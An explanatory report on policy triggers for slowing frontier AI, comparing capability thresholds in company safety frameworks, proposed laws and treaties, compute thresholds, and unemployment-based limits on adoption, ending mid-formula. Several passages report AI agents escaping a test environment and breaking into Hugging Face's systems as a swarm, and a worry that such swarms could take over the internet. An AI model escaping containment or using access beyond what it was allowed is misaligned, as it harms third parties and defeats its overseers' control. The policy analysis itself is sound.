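# When to slow AI: triggers based on dangerous capabilities and triggers based on society's ability to adapt

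## What is a trigger for slowing AI, and why would anyone want one?

A trigger for slowing AI is a rule, set in advance, that a specific observation will lead to a specific action to slow development. The observation may be about the technology, such as a company finding in tests that a new model can break into well-defended computer systems. It may also be about society, such as unemployment passing a certain level, a promised law still not being in force, or a lack of public agreement. People who propose triggers mostly accept that AI development should continue for now, but they want companies or governments to commit today to slowing it if a particular thing happens.

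The debate is mainly about frontier models, the most capable current AI systems, which a small number of companies build. By 2024, three of these companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published policies that tied their own conduct to what their models could do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer on such policies, gives their general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A trigger based on social conditions can take the same form, with a fact about workers, laws or public opinion in place of X.

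### The five parts of a trigger

The *indicator* is the quantity or fact that the trigger depends on, such as a test score or the unemployment rate, and the *threshold* is the value at which the trigger fires. Somebody has to *decide* that the indicator has reached the threshold. The *slowing action* is what happens then, and the *release condition* is what must be true before the slowdown ends.

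Two examples from the summer of 2026 show the parts in use. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, "Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must act. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it described the resulting slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second example, on unemployment, comes from Anthropic's policy recommendations for the United States (2026). Anthropic would support limits on the pace of displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to AI, if unemployment reached around 10%. The latest rate at the time was 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026).

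| Part | Capability example (OpenAI) | Unemployment example (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Results of cybersecurity evaluations, together with expert assessments | The US unemployment rate |
| Threshold | The model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | About 10% |
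| Who decides | OpenAI, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Government, with a new unit to flag early signals |
| Slowing action | A two-week pause in some training, a hold on the largest planned training run, and a pause in work on Astra that falls short of stricter security rules | Regulations and incentives for firms that manage the pace of displacement |
| Release condition | Paused work resumes once it meets the security rules; the largest run waits for more evidence of alignment | None for the slowdown |

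Neither example is complete. OpenAI had committed in advance to adequate safeguards during development, but that commitment does not specify how long a pause lasts or which training it covers. The company decided both in August. It also had another reason to slow besides Astra's test results. In July, some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The release condition for the largest run is only an outline, and an outsider cannot tell how much evidence of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend) would be enough.

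Anthropic's gap is larger. The company distinguishes a temporary shock, after which employment recovers, from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. Ending a slowdown when unemployment fell back below 10% would work reasonably well after a temporary shock. But if demand for labour fell for good, unemployment might never drop that far, and the slowdown could continue indefinitely.

### Slowing development and slowing rollout

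A development slowdown limits the training or improvement of the most advanced models. A rollout slowdown limits how fast companies release existing models or put them to work. OpenAI provides for both, at different levels of danger. It does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Anthropic's proposal for 10% unemployment concerns rollout.

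A government that picks the wrong kind of limit may achieve little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, so a limit on public release would not have prevented it. Similarly, a ban on training new models might do little to protect jobs, because it would not stop businesses from adopting the models that already exist. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research, Anthropic expects major changes even if the abilities of models froze at today's level, because the wider economy is still early in that adoption.

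### Automatic triggers, false alarms and misses

Triggers also differ in how much discretion they leave. With an automatic trigger, crossing the threshold leads directly to slowing. A weaker kind only prompts somebody to consider whether to slow. One of OpenAI's newer rules is close to automatic. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a mistake. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic's unemployment proposal is closer to the weaker kind, since somebody would still have to write and enact the rules on displacement after unemployment reached 10%.

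Automatic rules need good thresholds too. A US programme established in 1970 extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The company suggests making the extension of benefits automatic and uniform across states, but it does not suggest an automatic rule for slowing AI.

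A trigger can fire when it should not, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when it should, which is a miss. Moving the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other. The Carnegie Endowment describes a buffer, where the developer acts when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. A buffer makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" worked as a buffer, and in Astra's case the early warning proved right. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

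A better indicator can reduce both errors, but the two in the table have known faults. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, may miss an ability because the testers prompted the model poorly, or raise a false alarm because the model had memorised similar tasks. Unemployment can reach 10% in a recession unrelated to AI, and, as Anthropic concedes, it can stay low while the pay, security and quality of people's work get worse.

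### Why make the slowdown conditional?

Much of the appeal of a trigger is that people can agree to it while disagreeing about the danger. In 2024 some thought that a model able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction could arrive at any moment, while others thought it very distant or impossible. The Carnegie Endowment argued that both groups could accept the same commitment. Those who expected the danger soon would expect protections soon, and the doubters would expect the commitment to require little more than some tests. In an early survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought that AI labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which suggests that this kind of agreement is easy to find. It is less clear how much the experts agreed on, because each could have imagined a different threshold.

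Slowing AI also delays whatever good the systems would have done. A conditional rule avoids delaying models that pose no serious risk. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* discusses why anyone should pause already, and quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who compared the worry about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The article replies that technology can advance suddenly. After one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, a few months of training might be enough to reach human-level AI. This is an argument for writing the rule early, but it doesn't settle when to slow.

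Competition also makes it hard to slow AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everybody slowed. A conditional promise may be easier to obtain than an immediate one. A company or state that refuses to give up its lead today might agree to slow in circumstances that it considers unlikely, or that would frighten it as much as its competitors. Supporters of the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty add that once the most powerful states had signed, each would want to verify that the others complied. A reader who annotated *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* on the forum LessWrong answered "How, exactly?" and asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. The objection has force,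 because a promise to slow could lapse just when competition is most intense. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause that releases a company when a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models.

Others think the time for conditions has passed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the same forum, imagines the rule that a careful person might have written in 2020: pause if AI behaves deceptively or appears misaligned. It argues that models have since done so or come close, so companies should pause now. The argument exposes a real weakness in triggers, because people who write a new condition whenever the old one is met will never slow down. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that over 50,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far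 more capable than people, until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. This ban would need no threshold to trigger it, because it would start at once and last until those conditions were met.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and workers have come to depend on the technology and formed habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

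A trigger is one way to work around the Collingridge dilemma. People agree on the response while agreement is still easy, and later evidence determines when it takes effect. This helps only if they pick the right indicator. The Carnegie Endowment admits that today's commitments might look ill-conceived in a few years, and that risks nobody has yet thought of could matter more.

Capability thresholds and social conditions face different halves of the dilemma. A developer can test a model before anyone has come to harm, when holding it back is still fairly easy, but the harm is then only a prediction. An absorption indicator, which measures whether workers, institutions or the public are keeping up with AI, depends less on prediction, but some of the damage may have happened by the time it changes. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that commitments made in advance suit risks that build up over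 many small incidents, and thinks that noticing and reacting may work better for them. Job loss looks like such a risk. Anthropic's recommendations illustrate one problem with waiting. The company wants to extend investment accounts to more Americans now, because the accounts need years to grow and are of little use if they start after the disruption has become visible.

### Two statements from 2026

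In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies publicly asked for the means to slow the whole field. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, according to Scientific American. The paper reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the length of the tasks AI models could complete had been doubling roughly every four months. It said this trend might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

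Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". This gives both a social and a technical reason for slowing, but does not settle what should happen if alignment research had caught up and society had not. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but leaves all three open. It expects that it would slow down if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, but thinks a pause by one lab would mostly change who is in front.

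The second statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). A few days later Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, Axios reported.

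The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a slowdown now or name a threshold for one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the letter's careful wording for its broad support, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the same wording downplays the danger.

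The signers' comments support Mowshowitz's view. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. By one count on the day of publication, the signers made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement is good evidence that many senior people in the industry want a way to slow AI, but it gives little indication of when they would use it.

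Company leaders have since asked for more. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a 30 November essay in which Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, and in an accompanying post Altman wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Those limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". This again combines a technical condition with a social one, without giving a number for either.

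### Four tests for a trigger

Anyone who wants to turn such wishes into a rule has to choose an indicator and a threshold, and can put four questions to each candidate:

- **Measurability:** can anyone observe the indicator well enough to know when it has reached the threshold?
- **Lag:** how much time passes between a change in the world and the moment the slowing action takes effect?
- **Manipulability:** can a company, a government or an AI model shift the indicator without changing what it stands for?
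- **Legitimacy:** do the people who set the trigger, and who decide that it has fired, have the right to do so?

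## Which proposals slow AI when models become dangerously capable?

A trigger based on capability starts from a threat, meaning a particular way in which AI could cause severe harm. For example, a small group might want to release a dangerous pathogen but not know how to make one. The threshold is the ability that would supply the missing knowledge, such as guiding a person with basic laboratory training through the whole process. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they check for this ability with substitutes, such as exam questions about the hardest steps, or trials in which some people attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help and others with only the internet. The developer or a regulator then judges from the results whether the model has reached the threshold, and acts if it has.

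Small changes to a threshold's definition can greatly affect which models meet it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy set this threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI improves. Version 3.1 specified the pace of improvement (Anthropic, 2026). Doubling researchers' productivity can speed up progress by much less than that. If half of a project's time is researchers' work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run, researchers who work twice as fast shorten the project by only a quarter. Progress is then about 1.3 times as fast, well short of the threshold.

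### Origins

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, was an early plan for the whole industry. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed the tests, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would resume once they had studied the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its policy and promised to pause if it could not put protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls policies of this kind "if-then commitments". Karnofsky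 later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to pause.

### What three company frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so these thresholds are convenient to compare.

When Anthropic reaches its threshold, it has to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety aims that it says are not hard commitments. Its policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer gives a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. Williams and Freund explain that the company will adopt stronger protections if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It reasons that if it slowed down by itself, less responsible developers could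 take the lead. A few commitments apply whatever competitors do. For example, at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has to maintain at least its existing safeguards.

None of the main changes that Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3, the last of them from May 2026, makes a pause compulsory. Version 3.1 says the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this leaves the decision to Anthropic's discretion instead of setting a trigger. The difference already has practical consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

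OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) comes closest to a rule for stopping development. AI self-improvement counts as "Critical" if a model can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This threshold is high, since it requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. Anthropic's requires a doubling, although the two companies use different baselines.

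Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as it stood in 2025, defines a capability level by AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but does not specify how much acceleration counts. Before the company releases a model that has reached this level, it has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the risk acceptably low. In September 2025, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of such models.

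| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | AI doubles the 2018–2024 pace of progress | AI progresses at five times the 2024 pace, or a model works as a superhuman researcher | AI progress accelerates substantially |
| Are safeguards compulsory? | Only work towards goals that the company may miss | Yes, including during development | Yes, with a safety case |
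| Does release have to stop? | No | Yes, until safeguards are adequate | Yes, until the company accepts the safety case |
| Does development have to stop? | No | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No, but large-scale internal use has to wait |

So the same event could stop one of these companies from training, stop another from releasing a model, and leave the third free to continue, even though all three worry about the same thing. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the capability threshold at which they would pause development, which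 leaves competitors and governments little to rely on. The grades cover only what the companies wrote, and the companies may behave better or worse than their documents.

### Capability compared with safeguards

Crossing a capability threshold often does not slow AI, because the outcome usually depends on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for that capability. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had implemented the required safeguards and carried out a follow-up assessment.

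A rule that requires safeguards to keep up with dangerous capabilities slows AI only until the safeguards are ready. If a model gains a dangerous ability in March, the developer waits three months if the safeguards are ready in June, and doesn't wait if they were ready in February. The rule therefore rewards developers for working on safeguards early, and it specifies when the slowdown ends. Once the safeguards are in place, it does nothing for people who want AI slowed for other reasons, such as giving workers time to retrain.

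It also requires judging the safeguards, which can be harder than judging the ability. A single demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a safeguard that has withstood a hundred attempts to get around it may still fail on the next one.

Anthropic's current policy also lets the company argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose a similar one. Williams and Freund report that if a decision to go ahead rests partly on this argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the supporting risk report. Allowing the argument is more honest than pretending that one company controls the total risk, but it weakens the trigger, since each company could cite the others' models while the danger from all of them rises.

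How dangerous a model is also depends on defences outside the companies. Anthropic's *Policy* page describes a plan for governments that combines rules for developers with public investment in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. A model that can find flaws in old software is less dangerous once the software's owners have fixed them. A fixed capability threshold doesn't adjust for such changes, so it could become too strict as defences improve, or too lax if they get worse.

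### A legal power to block release

A company can change a rule it sets for itself, and that rule does not bind its rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a US law that would bind its rivals too. It published the plan together with its recommendations on job displacement (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the plan to the rules for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of training compute, the computing work that goes into training it. The tests would cover four areas:

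- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop;
- automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the government decided, based on the test results, that a model presented "unacceptable risks", it could block or deter deployment. Amodei also wants unsafe releases reversed. This power would cover only the four areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would have to secure their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

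The indicator in this proposal is a third party's assessment of risk, and the slowing action is a limit on rollout. That limit does not cover dangers that arise before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The word "unacceptable" is also vague. A regulator would have to turn it into thresholds, and two regulators with the same test results could reach opposite decisions. This flexibility has some value when the dangers are changing quickly, but a developer could not be sure in advance what would stop a release.

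Amodei expects that stronger measures may be necessary later, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. This second condition is a comparison and does not yet set a threshold. He would wait because rules written too early might impose useless work while missing the real dangers. He thinks this was true of testing rules in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic favoured laws that only required disclosure.

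### Why the rules count computing power

Anthropic's plan uses training compute to decide which models need testing. This is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a dangerous ability shows up only once a model exists and somebody has tested it well. Outsiders can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. Compute is also broadly related to ability, and Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more compute.

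For language models, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so the model is over that line. It is under the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers. Crossing either line brings duties such as assessing risks or publishing safety plans. It does not by itself slow anything.

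Compute is a poor measure of danger. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually lets through more capable models. This could happen faster as AI takes over more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). A specialised biology model can also be dangerous with far less training compute than a general chatbot.

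Training compute also does not measure what happens after training. A developer can let a model work on a problem for longer, or run many copies of it together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted as a swarm, and training compute does not reflect the number of agents in a swarm. It also does not measure safeguards, which often determine whether a model should go ahead.

For these reasons, compute works better as a filter for deciding which models must be tested than as a trigger for deciding which projects must stop. With a filter, a false alarm only makes a company run unnecessary tests instead of ending a harmless project, so regulators can set the threshold low enough to miss fewer dangerous models.

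### Agreements between states

National rules don't cover developers in other countries. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty from section 1, at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. The public AI safety institutes that several countries have set up would decide how close is too close. This gives the decision to bodies that do not sell AI, but it postpones the choice of a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) by Scholefield, Martin and Barten presents a later, more detailed version, in which a compute threshold determines which projects need close oversight and a network of institutes audits developers' models, security and management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

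*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter plan that relies much more on compute limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one thirty-sixth of the number used to train Llama 3.1. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and would track AI chips to verify compliance. Neither ban would depend on first finding a dangerous ability. The researchers accept that this would stop many harmless models, because they think that missing a single dangerous one could be fatal and that tests might not give warning in time.

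*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, proposes much less drastic measures for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI research. Developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers, quickly tell their government about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and prevent the theft of important software. These are conditions for continuing development, and none of them requires a halt. But it is hard to see how a developer that could not meet them could responsibly continue at the same speed.

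### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) goes further than his June plan, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. And the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His concern is again the gap between capabilities and safeguards.

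The essay does not make slowing wait for a threshold. Amodei wants companies to slow the improvement of their models now, so that risk prevention can keep up. The condition he names is for moving on: companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators confirm that they have done so. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He sets out three steps:

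1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

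Amodei's account of why he did not support a pause in 2023 implies a capability condition. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying them. They can learn a great deal from current models, and an "extra year or two" to do so could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society needs more time for public deliberation, but in this essay he presents that as a benefit of slowing, not a condition for speeding up again.

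*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. A speed limit would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the law would also control the overall pace of frontier AI development. The duty to assess risks would apply each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, which closes part of the gap in the June plan (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard. He argues that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

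Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait applies to every new frontier model, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. The rule therefore avoids most of the errors in capability testing, though somebody still has to decide which models count as new and frontier. It also applies equally to a company with excellent safeguards and one with none.

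Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, along with two other measures:

| Measure | What it applies to | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a model helps to improve future models | Every model that advances the frontier | After 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
| Delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Anthropic's next generation of models | In January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
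| Pause in general release | New frontier models | When the classifiers that detect misuse have improved |

Only the 14-day wait is fully a trigger, because Anthropic fixed it in advance and it will apply to each new model. The other two are decisions about particular models, and Anthropic judges for itself when it has done enough. Amodei said that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay in pretraining. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He does give one condition for a full stop. Anthropic believes that AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to meeting this condition, because it depends on the company's own belief.

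The obvious complaint about the 14-day wait is that it is very short. The Straits Times contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei's reply to the general worry is that even a limited delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. He also points out that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even the six-week delay in pretraining is a real sacrifice.

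The actual effect could be smaller than the sum of the waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock tested the rule in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This explanation is persuasive, though the exact figures deserve little trust because they depend on one forecasting model. By these estimates, even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months, while Amodei's September essay hoped for one or two years. To gain that much time, a speed limit would probably also have to restrict research with the models that companies already use, or the training of new ones.

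## Which proposals slow AI when workers are displaced too fast?

Slowing AI research would do little for an accounts clerk whose employer is replacing staff with models already on sale. Proposals that focus on workers therefore mostly target adoption, meaning how fast firms hand existing jobs to AI. The main example is the AI company Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which sorts its recommendations for the US government into three tiers by how badly AI has disrupted work. It is also the source of the 10% unemployment threshold in section 1.

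| Tier | Unemployment | Main support for workers | Measures that slow displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with skills losing value quickly | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants | Tax credits for firms that retrain and keep their workers when they adopt AI |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out | Regulations and incentives for firms |
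| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps a basic income or public stakes in AI companies | None specified |

Wage insurance is a temporary, capped top-up for people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic gives no exact threshold for the top tier. It could mean the US unemployment peak of 14.8% in April 2020 or the peak of roughly 25% in 1933, and the range in which it would support rules on displacement could be narrow or wide depending on which.

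Anthropic prefers the unemployment rate as the primary trigger because people widely understand it, governments measure it regularly and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's announcement of the framework, adds that if growth and unemployment both accelerate, high unemployment is the strongest single sign that much of society is missing out on the gains.

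Governments should also watch labour force participation (the share of adults who have or want a job), underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. Anthropic sets no threshold for any of these, so they could inform a decision but not trigger one. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests that hiring and participation might be better measures than unemployment. Many of those affected would stop looking for work or never start, so the unemployment rate would not count them.

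### A brake on adoption

Anthropic argues that if AI became a general substitute for human labour, retraining and job matching might not restore full employment, and policymakers would have to consider "the pace of AI rollout". If disruption reached Tier 2 levels, exceeding the economy's ability to adapt, the company would support government regulations and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement". It insists that these apply uniformly, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

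It is unclear whether 10% unemployment alone would be enough to slow the rollout. The announcement mentions slower rollout under the 10% scenario, but only if AI becomes a general substitute for labour. This condition would help rule out an ordinary recession, although someone would have to judge when AI had met it. Anthropic also doesn't say what the rules would require. They could cap layoffs, tax automation or pay firms to keep workers.

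Anthropic's proposal concerns the rollout of AI and the displacement of workers, and is based on the spread of abilities that AI already has or will gain within roughly a year. Under such rules, a bank might have to replace its call-centre staff over five years instead of one, while the company that supplied the AI kept training a better model. The Windfall Trust misreads the proposal when it reports that Anthropic "conditionally supports a slowdown of AI development", perhaps because Anthropic's demand for uniform rules "across the field" is loosely worded. Limiting adoption could slow development by reducing the sales that help pay for training, but Anthropic does not propose it for that purpose.

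Some plans, such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", do the reverse. As the Windfall Trust describes it, Plan A would restrict computing power and progress in algorithms through an agreement between the United States and China, while letting AI spread widely outside the riskiest uses. Supporters of Plan A and of Anthropic's plan could both say they want to slow AI, yet disagree about almost everything a government should do.

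### Why firms might automate too fast

Economists usually presume that a firm should automate when a machine does the work more cheaply, because society then produces more and the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. An argument for slowing automation has to show where this reasoning fails. Several recent papers argue that it fails because displaced workers move to new occupations slowly, cannot easily borrow or insure against the loss, and are rarely compensated in full.

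In *Inefficient Automation* (2024), Beraja and Zorzi find that a tax on automation is worthwhile on efficiency grounds alone, even for a government that doesn't mind inequality, because displaced workers have trouble borrowing. Suppose automation cuts a worker's pay from $60,000 to $40,000, and she needs eight years to work her way back up in a new occupation. If she could borrow against her later earnings, she could spread the loss over her whole career. Lenders usually won't allow this, so she has to cut her spending in the worst years. The firm that automated her job weighed its costs and profits at the market interest rate and had no reason to consider when the loss would hurt her most. A tax that slows automation raises her income in those early years.

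They then fitted their model to the US economy, using the decline in pay for routine jobs since 1980. Automation took 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years under the best policy. The tax on investment in automation started at about 5%, rose to nearly 7% over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25.

The overall gain was modest, equivalent to 0.20% more consumption. Workers in automated occupations gained 0.80%, while other workers lost 0.19% and later generations lost 0.08%. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4%, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size. The result also assumes that the government cannot give displaced workers enough money to get them through the bad years.

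Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy by asking how much a tax on technology would help the workers who are still stuck in declining jobs. In simplified notation, their formula for the best tax rate at a given time is

τ = Σ (W / M) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × ε,

where the sum runs over groups of workers. W is a group's total wages and M is total spending on the technology. The ratio χ / χ̄ compares the social value of an extra dollar for that group with its average value across all households. The last term, ε, is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when firms use 1% more of the technology.

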